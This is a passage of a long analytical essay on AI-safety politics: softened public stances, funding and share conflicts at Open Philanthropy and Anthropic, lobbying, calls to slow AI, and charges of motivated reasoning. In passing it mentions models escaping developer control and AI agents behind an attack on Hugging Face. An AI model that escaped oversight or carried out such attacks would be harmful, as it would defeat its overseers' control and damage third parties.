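Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, a London AI company, made the best-known case against softening one's views in public in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023). They accused people in AI safety of wanting the AI race to stop while publicly supporting much milder measures to protect their credibility. They called this lying and argued that it was self-defeating, because officials will assume no serious person wants a halt if they never hear one ask for it.

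Someone who asks for a testing law, sincerely thinks it would help and doesn't mention what else they want is doing something for which "lying" is too strong a word. The word fits better if an official asks whether the law would be enough and the adviser says yes without believing it. Amodei came close to that by promoting transparency rules that he later admitted were never enough, but he had called them a place to start, which implied that more should follow.

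Some evidence suggests that officials tolerate bluntness about the danger of AI. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, reported in 2025 that it had briefed more than 70 British legislators directly on the risk of extinction. By the end of that year, more than 100 had backed its campaign statement. However, the statement asked for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, which is well short of a ban. These results suggest that legislators will listen to talk of extinction, but they are much weaker evidence that legislators would support the strictest policy. ControlAI also has an interest in reporting success, and nobody gave a similar group of legislators a gentler briefing for comparison.

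People have drawn opposite lessons from the shift in public opinion after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The researcher who remembered the "miasma of fear" argued that years of quiet influence in Washington counted for little once opinion moved. Someone replied that opinion moved because ChatGPT let millions of people see what AI could do, so the episode was evidence that demonstrations change minds and hardly any evidence that a few people speaking frankly can.

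### The dispute over the July wording

Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz argued over these tactics clause by clause when *Pacing the Frontier* came out. They have similar fears and neither works for a lab, so their disagreement is mostly about tactics.

Soares objected that opening a sentence with "To realize AI's potential" presents AI as a good thing that needs a little extra care. He thought ordinary readers would take "address emerging risks" to mean models breaking out of test environments, while many signatories would take it to mean machines that replace humanity. He saw the mention of security measures as false comfort, since he expects none to hold a superintelligence that can improve itself. He suggested saying instead that society "may need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

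Mowshowitz strongly agreed with that sentence and was sad that the organisers hadn't used something like it, but he thought the word "stop" would have lost a lot of signatories. He praised "pace" as a word that people hadn't already learned to oppose, and agreed that "emerging risks" was deliberately ambiguous. He saw the reference to work already under way as a pitch to the White House, whereas Soares read it as an attempt to look in control. Mowshowitz also defended security and oversight as necessary, even if not sufficient.

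So both men had a valid concern. Soares's wording would have been clearer, but fewer people would have signed it. More people signed the actual wording, but an official who reads it can't tell how many signatories fear extinction.

The early reactions don't show which drawback was greater. The forecaster Peter Wildeford read the letter as almost "a call for help", and some journalists took it for a demand to slow down immediately, so not everyone took the soft wording to mean that the employees were relaxed. A reader of Mowshowitz who sometimes talks to policymakers said such statements are very useful because they give officials cover to act. Another reader expected no effect on a government that is unwilling to let international bodies make decisions about military technology, and recalled that physicists' letters against nuclear weapons had achieved little.

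Soares ended by thanking the organisers and calling the statement progress. Someone who supports a ban can evidently welcome a weaker statement and still want the ban.

### Advisers with funders behind them

Access also raises the opposite worry, that people with outside funding say too much in government. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a 2023 *Politico* investigation, found more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks whose salaries Open Philanthropy paid through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The three senators who led work on AI legislation for the majority leader each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another senator's fellow had come directly from OpenAI.

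Critics thought these fellows would draw Congress's attention to the danger of extinction and away from problems that AI was already causing, such as bias and misinformation. They also saw a financial conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that Open Philanthropy's experts would push for advanced AI to require licences that only the biggest companies could obtain.

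Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme had no policy goals, did not select people for their belief in long-term risks and did not direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows. *Politico* found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophes. Open Philanthropy also wrote there that it valued ideological diversity and did not require any particular worldview. Senators' offices said that the senators made their own decisions and that senior staff supervised the fellows.

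If the advisers were serving Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic, their advice should have matched what the company wanted. But Jason Matheny, who led the think tank RAND and sat on a trust that helps to govern Anthropic, recommended licensing. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark publicly opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, and said that its rules prevented funders from influencing its conclusions. The disagreement over licensing counts against the claim that the advisers served Moskovitz's financial interests. But a foundation worried about catastrophe may still have placed many people in Washington who shared its worry.

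A later case has the same weakness. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes how Matheny, then at the White House, brought in Ben Buchanan from a Georgetown University centre funded almost entirely by Open Philanthropy. Buchanan helped design limits on selling advanced chips to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the next administration to keep them. Senator Ted Cruz had already accused AI companies of using such appointments to shape policy from inside.

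Buchanan replied that he had worked for American leadership in AI throughout his career, had followed the ethics rules and had answered only to the president and senior White House staff. Georgetown kept paying his salary while he was in government, but the government reimbursed it every month, so the foundation was not paying for his government work. The newspaper concedes that donors often support people who already agree with them. Such selection can still give a rich donor's opinions more weight in government than they would otherwise have.

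Fellowships could be a good place to study this. Researchers could compare what fellows wrote before and after their placements, and compare Horizon's fellows with those of TechCongress, a similar programme. If the two groups started with the same views but their views later diverged, the funder or the training would be a plausible cause. If their views differed from the start, selection would explain more of the difference.

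### Telling a tactic from a hidden belief

The best way to find a gap between what someone says publicly and privately is to compare what they say in public, in private, anonymously, and once their job no longer constrains them. The table shows how to interpret four simple patterns.

| Wants, in private or anonymously | Asks for in public | Asks for after leaving the job | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
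| Testing law | Testing law | Testing law | No gap |
| Ban | Testing law | Ban | The job kept them quiet |
| Ban | Testing law | Testing law | They think the modest request works better |
| Testing law | Ban | Testing law | They overstated their demand, to please supporters or as an opening bid |

The last row matters because campaign groups, too, can limit what their staff say. Someone employed to demand a ban would find it hard to say publicly that a testing law was enough.

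Kokotajlo's mild first demands after leaving OpenAI resemble the third row. But leaving a job can also change which tactics make sense. A former employee who has no meetings to lose may decide that a blunt demand now works better, and would then look as if the job had silenced them.

Asking people for their reasons helps, as long as they answer before they know how things will turn out. Amodei's admission about transparency rules came after public opinion had shifted, when it was convenient to say he had wanted more all along. Lab employees, advisers and campaigners could write down which policy they want, which one they ask for in public and why the two differ. They could date the note and leave it with a university, which would open it when they change jobs.

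## Company shares, donations and grants

Holden Karnofsky has had one of the most obvious conflicts of interest in AI safety. For years he oversaw grants at Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of work on AI risk outside the labs, while married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder. Through her he had a financial interest in Anthropic and in OpenAI, her former employer.

### Karnofsky's shares and his wish for a pause

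Karnofsky (2024), in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, said he was moving to the think tank partly to end confusion about his role in Open Philanthropy's funding decisions. He stayed on Open Philanthropy's board. He planned to keep promoting a framework in which developers look for early warning signs of dangerous capabilities and promise in advance to pause if protections aren't ready by the time those signs appear.

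One reader replied that the conflict was more alarming in someone who influences national policy. The reader guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten people who would lose the most money if the world paused AI, and asked whether he would do anything about it. Karnofsky answered that his wife had no plan to sell all her shares. He said that the decision was hers, that the shares carried votes that matter to how Anthropic is run, and that he couldn't claim to be impartial while married to its president anyway. He added that he had publicly said the world would pause AI development if it were up to him. He believed almost everything he advocated would lower the value of the shares, if it affected them at all, but he didn't expect this to reassure everyone. Another reader urged him to push for a pause in his new job and to reduce the conflict if he could.

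He joined Anthropic itself in early 2025, and the sums have grown since. Each of the company's seven founders holds about 240 million shares, according to *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Each founder's stake is worth about $20 billion at the November 2026 offer price of $83.

Whether Karnofsky's proposals would lower the value of the shares depends on the alternative. A promise to pause when danger signs appear can only cost a lab money compared with having no rules, but it is worth a great deal compared with an immediate pause, because the lab can keep training models until someone finds the signs. If the framework drew people away from demanding an immediate pause, it may have raised the value of the shares even though every part of it was a burden. One critic of Open Philanthropy argued that its leaders had steered a lot of talent towards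 testing and voluntary company policies because they trusted the labs too much.

But a conditional pause also fits the view Karnofsky held in 2013, before Anthropic existed, that solving alignment would have to wait for better AI tools. He was open about wanting more than he was asking for, so he had no hidden belief that his wife's shares could explain.

Open Philanthropy's rules on conflicts of interest require staff who investigate grants to list their close relationships and financial interests at least once a year. The organisation can then make them tell other approvers about a conflict, bring in an independent reviewer or withdraw from the decision. These rules work for single grants, such as one to a spouse's employer, but they work less well for someone who decides which approaches to AI risk deserve money, since that person can affect Anthropic's prospects without handling any grant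 to it.

### What grantees feel able to say

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, mostly recommends grants that others fund. Its main funder is Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Oliver Habryka estimated in 2024 that Good Ventures gave away about $600 million a year across all causes on Open Philanthropy's advice, and that the whole field of AI safety spent about $400 million a year.

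Habryka also made the most detailed charge that this money makes people cautious. In his account, nobody tells grantees what they may say, but those who miss the hints get less and less. He thought grantees could safely criticise OpenAI by then. Criticising Anthropic was slightly risky, especially for anyone who said that the company was harming the world or ought to stop, while a mixture of praise and criticism was fine. He listed MIRI and his own organisation, Lightcone, among those that could no longer get funding. He also listed individuals, including Joe Carlsmith, whom Open Philanthropy was employing at the time. (He explained that he meant money for the work people themselves consider most important.)

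MIRI, which wants a halt, is the closest Habryka came to naming a case, but he gave no evidence that this position was why it couldn't get money. He called his account speculative, and he had lost funding himself. He attributed most of the caution to Moskovitz's reputation and ties to the Democratic Party, and said he did not think a conflict of interest caused the refusal to fund right-of-centre policy work. So even if he is right that grantees hold back, his account is poor evidence that anyone's Anthropic shares are the reason.

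Another critic said that Open Philanthropy had tried to block or restrain several people who wanted to explain the danger bluntly to policymakers, though less so over time. The critic expected it to answer that those people were too inexperienced, and suspected that its staff were also less sure that alignment is hard and thought Anthropic might solve it. A funder that believed this would prefer testing to campaigns for a halt even if it owned no shares.

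A member of Open Philanthropy's AI policy team responded to such criticism by saying they had personally believed since 2010 that if anyone builds superintelligence under anything close to current conditions, probably everyone will die or lose nearly all their power. They were less sure after taking other people's opinions into account. They also said that people who believe something like this should make their case loudly and repeatedly. A colleague collected examples of staff and grantees criticising frontier labs, although two of the writers listed worked for a publication that Open Philanthropy had never funded. The examples show that grantees can criticise labs and keep their grants, but not how many held back for fear of losing them.

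Moskovitz trusted Habryka's account of how people felt and accepted that his decisions had had a chilling effect. He said he had not intended this and would try to reduce it. Good Ventures had recently stopped funding several areas that made up less than 5% of its giving. It reopened some of them in October 2025, including some right-of-centre AI policy. Open Philanthropy itself called heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk.

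### When the donors are lab employees

Lab employees may soon have far more to give than Good Ventures. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, took several of the amounts in the table from the prospectus that Anthropic filed with American regulators. The rest are journalists' estimates, converted to the offer price.

| Source of the money | Value at $83 a share | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
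| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund (846.8 million shares) | $70 billion | The fund has the shares, but Anthropic has announced no timetable for giving |
| Shares pledged by employees | About $20 billion | Most employees cannot give most of their shares before spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's matching gifts | About $46 billion | Depends on employees' pledges |
| Founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112 billion | "Voluntary, revocable" and not legally binding |

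About half of the staff take part in the donation programme. ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports a workforce of 5,300, so the average participant has pledged about $7.6 million. Most of this will probably go to causes such as global health. But if 1% of the employees' shares and the company's match went to AI safety, that would be more than $650 million, well above Habryka's figure for the whole field's spending in a year.

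People who give shares away still have an interest in their price. A founder who keeps the pledge still has shares worth about $4 billion, and a fall in the share price also leaves less money for the causes that receive the other 80%. For long-serving employees, Anthropic adds three shares for every one they pledge. If one of them pledges shares worth $1 million and the price falls 10%, charities lose $400,000. Anthropic's board may also give the Public Benefit Fund another 2% of the company each time the company's value rises 50% above a baseline, which *TechCrunch* reported as the offer price. The first such rise could bring charities about $42 billion more. Even an employee who doesn't care about personal wealth may therefore have a strong charitable reason to dislike rules that would lower the share price.

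Organisations that hope for this money have a reason to stay on good terms with the people who will give it. A group that calls for Anthropic to shut down could still attract donations from some Anthropic employees, since many are very worried about AI, but it would be asking them to fund a campaign that would make their remaining shares nearly worthless if it succeeded.

### Company money in politics

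In February, Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that promotes AI safeguards. It listed four priorities it had in common with the group: transparency rules, a federal framework that would override state laws only if it was stronger, controls on chip exports, and rules aimed at biological weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic said these policies were not self-serving, because they would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself.

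That is true of transparency, but scrutiny is a small burden for a company that already publishes its tests. Export controls help Anthropic directly by making it harder for Chinese rivals to catch up. None of the four would have slowed its work much. By July, when Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million, it said transparency alone was not enough and wanted governments to be able to slow or block the deployment of dangerous models, which could be a much greater burden on the company.

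Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) described the first gift as money for a group that backs candidates. Anthropic later said that neither gift could be used to influence an election. The gifts can still help campaigns indirectly, because a group that receives $40 million for public education can spend more of its other money on campaigns.

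Anthropic has supplied less than half of Public First Action's money, though. The group had raised more than $80 million before Anthropic's second gift, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), so the company's share was at most a quarter in June and at most about 40% after July. Dario Amodei separately gave $1 million of his own money to a political committee that favours AI regulation, according to Baeza Garcia's *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (2026).

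On the other side, executives from OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, according to Capital Brief's *Anthropic donates USD20m to US political group backing AI regulation*. The group planned to spend $125 million in 2026 on candidates who support lighter regulation. Anthropic and OpenAI would both make money from powerful AI, yet people at the top of each were funding opposite policies. A frontier lab's financial interest is evidently not enough to predict which side its money will go to.

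### Who pays for calls for a ban

Groups that call for a ban have donors too. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute crypto-tokens worth about $665 million. The institute organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause and a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped to found the institute and has also been a major donor to MIRI. He led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. If he still has his Anthropic shares, he has funded groups whose proposed ban would cost him a lot of money.

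If the groups themselves became more moderate, they could lose donors who gave, and staff who joined, because they wanted a ban. They would also lose the demand that sets them apart, and would have to compete with many other organisations that already ask for testing laws, including one that has raised more than $80 million. A campaigner who privately came to think that alignment was manageable would therefore have a reason not to say so, because it could reduce the group's income.

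On the other hand, most of the money in AI safety has come from funders who prefer milder measures than these groups propose. A group that cared only about its income would probably have chosen to work on testing and transparency. This suggests that the groups' founders believed what they said when they started. It is weaker evidence of what they believe now, because a group with loyal donors can lose a lot by changing its position. Similarly, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI before they had any shares in their new company, which is stronger evidence of their beliefs then than of their beliefs now.

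### Which rules would cost a leading lab

A rough calculation shows how differently the main proposals would affect a founder with $20 billion in shares. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at the offer price. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), so investors were paying about 22 times annual sales at that rate, mostly for future growth.

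The results in the table are based on four guesses: that investors discount future profits by 10% a year, that Anthropic has a 50% chance of staying among the leaders, that its shares are worthless if it does not, and that a company unable to build more capable models would be worth five times its annual sales. Therefore, only the rough size of each result matters.

| Rule | Further assumption | Founder's loss |
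|---|---|---|
| Compulsory tests and audits | Cost the company $50 million a year | $15 million |
| One-year slowdown for every lab | Chance of staying ahead doesn't change | $1.8 billion |
| One-year slowdown for every lab | Chance of staying ahead rises to 55% | Nothing |
| Government power to block a release | 10% chance of a one-year block on Anthropic alone, which would halve its chance of staying ahead | $1.1 billion |
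| One-year halt by Anthropic alone | Chance of staying ahead falls to 25% | $11 billion |
| Ban on more capable AI | Growth in capabilities ends | $15.5 billion |

A ban would cost the founder about a thousand times as much as audits would. Audits might protect the company, because their $50 million cost is 0.07% of its annual sales but 10% of the sales of a rival that takes in $500 million. Big companies are often accused of regulatory capture when they welcome rules that smaller ones can't afford. But Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked for rules that spare smaller developers. If legislators followed his advice, the rules would burden only a few companies, most of which could easily pay.

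Someone who wanted only to protect the value of Anthropic shares could reasonably support or oppose a slowdown for every lab. It would delay Anthropic's profits, but it would also make it harder for other labs to overtake, and a rise of five percentage points in Anthropic's chance of staying ahead would cancel the whole loss from the delay.

Unpredictable government action may worry investors more than any particular law. In June 2026, after a clash between Anthropic and the administration, a cloud-computing analyst told Fortune (2026) that anyone betting on companies like Anthropic should have expected the government to intervene, and that it would probably do so again within weeks.

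### The calls to slow down

Amodei published his call to slow AI development on 12 September 2026. Murphy (2026) reports in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* that Altman and Musk backed it the same day. Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each lab, an agreement among labs in democratic countries to limit the pace of progress, and an attempt to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. He wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

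By the estimates above, he chose to take the cheap step alone and the expensive ones together with other labs. A chief executive protecting the share price would do this, but so would someone who thought that slowing down alone hands the lead to a less careful lab, so his choice doesn't show which motive he had.

Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions, because all his proposals help Anthropic and he was not worried enough to delay the sale of shares. He also doubts that the evaluators would stay independent, because if they earned a fifth of what the employees at the next desk earn, they would eventually apply for jobs there. He notes that bank supervisors also work inside banks, but they have the backing of a government.

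The prospectus is more awkward for Amodei. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors that its core plan was to have AI build better AI, that it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this, and that it would not slow down alone. It has also committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power. In November Amodei proposed a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Such a law would restrict the plan that investors had just paid for. He still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely.

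Altman's support is a problem for the simplest financial explanation. If Anthropic was ahead, a slowdown would have kept OpenAI behind, so a self-interested Altman should have objected. But it wasn't obvious who was ahead. Karpf thought Anthropic was winning in September, while Mowshowitz thought its models had fallen behind in practical quality that quarter. Rivals can also benefit from slowing down together, since each saves money on research without falling behind the others.

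That possibility is one reason competition law restricts such agreements. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had acknowledged that some forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. The lawsuit shows that a slowdown could harm customers, but not why the chief executives wanted one.

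### The leaked bill

The draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers looks more like a lobbyist's work. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Labs could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

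Even the danger Amodei described might not meet this bar. He called for a slowdown largely because of the attack on Hugging Face, which hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but he feared that similar AI agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to twelve months. A court might well decide that a danger up to a year away was not imminent.

The bar would also add about $74 billion to Anthropic's value, on the assumptions above, if it cut the chance of a one-year block from 10% to 1%. The draft would have overridden some state laws as well. In February, Anthropic had opposed overriding them unless Congress passed something stronger. Mowshowitz found the draft tougher than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, and wasn't sure it was better than no bill. Hashim argued that the draft could make dangerous releases harder to stop than they are now and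 use up a rare chance to pass stronger rules.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said that lawmakers had asked to see the company's June proposals as a bill. He added that the draft left out things Anthropic wanted, partly because the ideas about pacing were too new (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). That explains why the draft contained no slowdown, but not why it set a high bar, since the June proposals already included a power to block models. Fear of an arbitrary government and concern for the share price would both be reasons to set a high bar.

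*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) and other reports described how angry safety advocates were, and the company's position then changed. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying in November that federal law should mostly be a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying it should not protect companies from being sued. Both positions would cost Anthropic money. The wording of the company's next bill will be better evidence than the essay, especially if nobody expects the bill to leak.

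Nathan Calvin of Encode AI included the draft in a list of nine actions that he thought put Anthropic's commercial interests ahead of safety. The list also included deals for $500 billion of computing power and the weakening of the company's safety policy. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled some of these better, but listed safety measures that had cost it money, including support for California's transparency law, strict biological safeguards, a delayed model and a refusal to sell to Chinese companies. Mowshowitz agrees that these measures were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced the company to take several of them. Calvin and Amodei each chose their own examples, so neither list shows how Anthropic usually behaves when safety and profit conflict.

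### What would show that money changed a stance

A financial tie shows that someone has a motive. To show that the money affected what they said, researchers would need to know what the same person would have said without it. They can't assign shares at random, as the psychologists assigned sides in the court experiment.

Amodei asked for stricter rules in 2026 as his shares became far more valuable. This counts against the simplest version of the position explanation, which predicts that people ask for milder rules as their stake grows. It doesn't rule out a subtler version, in which he would have asked for a halt if he had owned no shares.

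A better comparison is between employees hired at different times. Two engineers who joined Anthropic six months apart may do the same job and share the same worries, but the earlier one may hold shares worth several times as much because the share price rose in between. If money matters, earlier hires should on average support milder rules than later ones, and the gap should be widest for the rules that would cost shareholders most. If both groups support a ban equally often, their shares probably don't explain their views. Researchers would have to include people who have left, such as Coxon.

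Funders could run a similar test on grantees. Many applications fall close to the funding cutoff, and the applicants just above it should be much like those just below. If 40% of the rejected group publicly criticised a frontier lab over the next two years and only 20% of the funded group did, the grant would be the likely cause. Detecting a gap of that size takes about 80 applicants in each group. The same comparison could show whether groups funded by donors who favour a ban become less willing to admit good news about alignment.

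Money from Anthropic's employees should start reaching advocacy groups in 2027, so researchers still have a few months to record what those groups say about the company beforehand.

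## Charges of motivated reasoning, judged by one standard

Owning shares in a lab, or having built a career on predicting doom, is a reason to give someone's word less weight, but it doesn't show that their argument is wrong. C. S. Lewis mocked people who treat a motive as a refutation in "Bulverism", an essay from the 1940s about an imaginary Ezekiel Bulver. As a boy, Bulver hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply that he only says so because he is a man. Bulver concludes that he never needs to refute his opponents, because he can assume they are wrong and explain what caused their error.

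Lewis also imagines a man who does his accounts and believes he has a lot of money in the bank. Others can find out whether this is wishful thinking only by checking his sums, not by studying his state of mind. It makes sense to ask why he made a mistake only if the sums are wrong.

Few people can check the technical arguments about superintelligence themselves, so they have to decide which experts to trust. In his 2001 paper "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?", the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence a novice can use when two experts disagree: how well each argues, whether other experts agree, their credentials, the interests that might bias them, and how often they have been right before. A motive is therefore legitimate evidence, but only one of the five kinds. Goldman also warned that agreement among many experts adds little if they are all repeating the same source.

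### How far a motive discounts testimony

To use invented numbers, suppose an unbiased expert is right 80% of the time about whether alignment is manageable or very hard. Suppose also that a lab job makes half of the experts who would have said "very hard" say "manageable" instead. The last column shows what a listener who started at 50% should believe after hearing one expert.

| Who speaks, and what they say | Chance of hearing it if alignment is manageable | Chance of hearing it if alignment is very hard | Listener's new belief that it is manageable |
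|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased expert: "manageable" | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Lab expert: "manageable" | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Unbiased expert: "very hard" | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Lab expert: "very hard" | 10% | 40% | 20% |

Reassurance from the lab expert is still some evidence, but much weaker than it would be from an unbiased expert. A warning from the lab expert deserves full weight, because the bias only works against warnings. Good news about alignment likewise deserves full weight when it comes from someone whose job is to campaign for a ban. These judgments depend on knowing which conclusion a person has a motive to favor.

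The calculation also assumes the bias exists. A critic who accuses a particular person of motivated reasoning needs evidence that the person has a motive, that their conclusion changes when the motive does, and that nothing else explains the conclusion equally well. The experiment on forensic experts provided this evidence because psychologists assigned the sides at random, but nobody in AI safety has evidence that good.

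### Ngo's charge against safety researchers at the labs

Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, makes the most detailed charge against lab staff. In *What just happened?* (2026), he argues that researchers who meant to advance alignment faster than capabilities ended up doing much of the work that made chatbots possible.

His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike saw it as a step towards supervising AI systems more capable than people. It also made language models pleasant to use. OpenAI's WebGPT, a model that could search the web, attracted safety researchers partly because a model that looks things up might be more honest. According to Ngo, WebGPT was the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. Irving then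 made the case for large language models at DeepMind. Anthropic's first paper proposed to study alignment in a helpful assistant, so its researchers had to build one first.

Ngo thinks people fooled themselves about what would have happened without them. Someone who wants to do a piece of work can nearly always imagine a future in which it helps. His example is "overhang", unused resources such as spare chips that could later allow a sudden and dangerous jump in capabilities. People argued that using up this slack now would make later progress slower and safer. They used the argument to defend faster work on algorithms, more investment and more public attention, each assuming that some other limit would hold AI back. Ngo remembers Sam Altman saying that faster algorithmic progress would reduce a surplus of computing power. When Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for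 chip factories, he concluded that Altman had been lying, though Altman may have changed his mind.

The best evidence in the essay concerns Christiano, who later wrote that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect without RLHF. Shortly before ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI had reported that its raters preferred a model trained with RLHF to a model more than 100 times as large that was trained without it. Ngo finds it suspicious that Christiano's defence omits this result. But Beth Barnes, another researcher, noted that the comparison probably overstated the benefit of RLHF, because the model had learned those particular raters' preferences. Ngo accepted that this could make the 100-fold figure much smaller.

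Ngo had to completely withdraw another accusation, that Amodei was unwilling to hold back a paper on scaling laws, which showed how predictably models improve with size. Readers pointed out that OpenAI had held the paper back for about six months, and one had heard that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo had inferred Amodei's unwillingness from his being the paper's senior author, a mistake that shows how easily people can assume a motive when they lack evidence.

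### What the replies change

Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising AI systems more capable than people, replied in the comments. He said he would have made many of Christiano's choices himself, and that he should rethink his career if those choices had made the world worse. But he didn't think Ngo had shown this. Today's models could do far more damage than they do, and most write out their reasoning in words that people can monitor. Marks gave past safety work some of the credit for this. He also defended RLHF as the simple method that researchers had to understand before they could tell whether a more complicated one was better.

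Ngo answered that he couldn't reliably compare the real world with one in which these researchers had stayed away, and he writes in his essay that he isn't confident speeding up AI was bad. A commenter named Lukas pointed out that the people Ngo accuses believed the benefits of their work outweighed the harm of acceleration. To show that they were rationalising, Lukas argued, Ngo needs either to weigh the benefits and harms or to find arguments too bad or inconsistent to be sincere. Lukas wasn't yet persuaded that Christiano's defence was that bad.

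Another commenter, Tom, made the charge easier to check. He argued that people should lose credibility if they say they will advance alignment faster than capabilities, mostly advance capabilities, and then explain that putting safety-minded people in power was worth it. Checking this requires dated statements and a record of what they did, not a theory of their psychology. *Safetywashing*, a paper on safety benchmarks, provides some evidence of the same kind. Scores on about half of the benchmarks it tested closely tracked general capabilities, so a lab can improve many of its "safety" scores just by building a stronger model, whatever its staff intend.

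Eliezer Yudkowsky's reaction to RLHF complicates Ngo's argument, because Yudkowsky had no lab job to protect. A reader recalled that Yudkowsky had praised an early OpenAI paper on using RLHF to train models to summarise text. He liked that the researchers had realised their method would break down if they pushed it too far, and had measured when it did. Ngo called the praise surprising and said it moved him a little towards thinking that RLHF had been a reasonable bet that looks bad in hindsight.

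Christiano and Jacob Hilton, who worked on WebGPT, left OpenAI for a small non-profit that does theoretical alignment research. People who were mainly after money and prestige would have been less likely to do that. Ngo replied that a lab job brings diminishing returns after a few years, so departures are only weak evidence against his account. That may be true, but if his account fits both staying and leaving, then neither choice is evidence of motivated reasoning.

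Jan Kulveit, who works with a research group in Prague, agreed with Ngo about the incentives but doubted that appeals to integrity would help. In early 2023 his group had ideas for making language models more capable, such as giving them space to write down their thoughts, and chose not to publish them. Nobody gives credit for withholding ideas, and for years the group struggled to find money and keep staff. Kulveit thinks that people in well-paid jobs rarely decide to do harm for money, but that their beliefs drift until the job looks helpful, and that "high intelligence is not protective" against this.

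He also applied the same point to Ngo, whose readers pay attention partly because he worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. Another commenter observed that Ngo's contrarian essays had won him plenty of status, so he too might be following an incentive. Ngo agreed that his position should make people more sceptical of him.

Ngo wants the community to treat appeals to hard-to-check counterfactuals as rationalisation by default, unless the speaker has shown a lot of integrity, for instance by criticising their employer. Lukas thought this would demand too much conformity. The default would also apply to many of the campaigners Ngo admires, because the claim that calling for a pause today makes a pause more likely in five years is no easier to check than the claim that RLHF made chatbots safer.

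### Habryka's charge against the whole field

Oliver Habryka makes a broader charge, that the incentives of the frontier labs shape how hard the whole field thinks alignment is. He thought the world might be better off if several existing fields had studied the problem separately, even with worse methods, because no single set of incentives could then have captured them all. Failing that, he wanted something like journals or courts to make the field's changes of opinion more deliberate.

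This is Goldman's warning about experts who repeat one source. It also makes the charge very hard to test, because lab staff and outside safety researchers would give similar estimates whether labs shaped everyone's outlook or had no influence at all. The 2021 survey found roughly that similarity for everyone except MIRI.

A better comparison is with people who don't depend on the labs. In the surveys, the median AI researcher gave extinction a 5% chance, while the median safety leader at the February 2026 summit gave extinction or permanent disempowerment a 25% chance. Even if lab incentives have made the safety field too calm, it is still far more worried than AI researchers in general. Habryka could reply that the field would be more worried still without those incentives, since the most worried people go into safety. To support that, he would need to show that risk estimates fell as the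 labs hired more of the field, and that they fell most among people with the closest ties to labs. He made the claim in passing, in an online discussion, and gave no such evidence.

### Are pessimists paid to worry?

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the best-known charge against pessimists in his 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He borrowed an economist's phrase, "Baptists and bootleggers", for the two groups that supported laws against selling alcohol, the first out of conviction and the second for profit. In his account, some people who warn about AI are true believers, while others are chief executives who want the government to protect them from competition. He also wrote that AI safety experts are paid to be doomers, and that scientists who fear their own inventions may be exaggerating the importance of their work.

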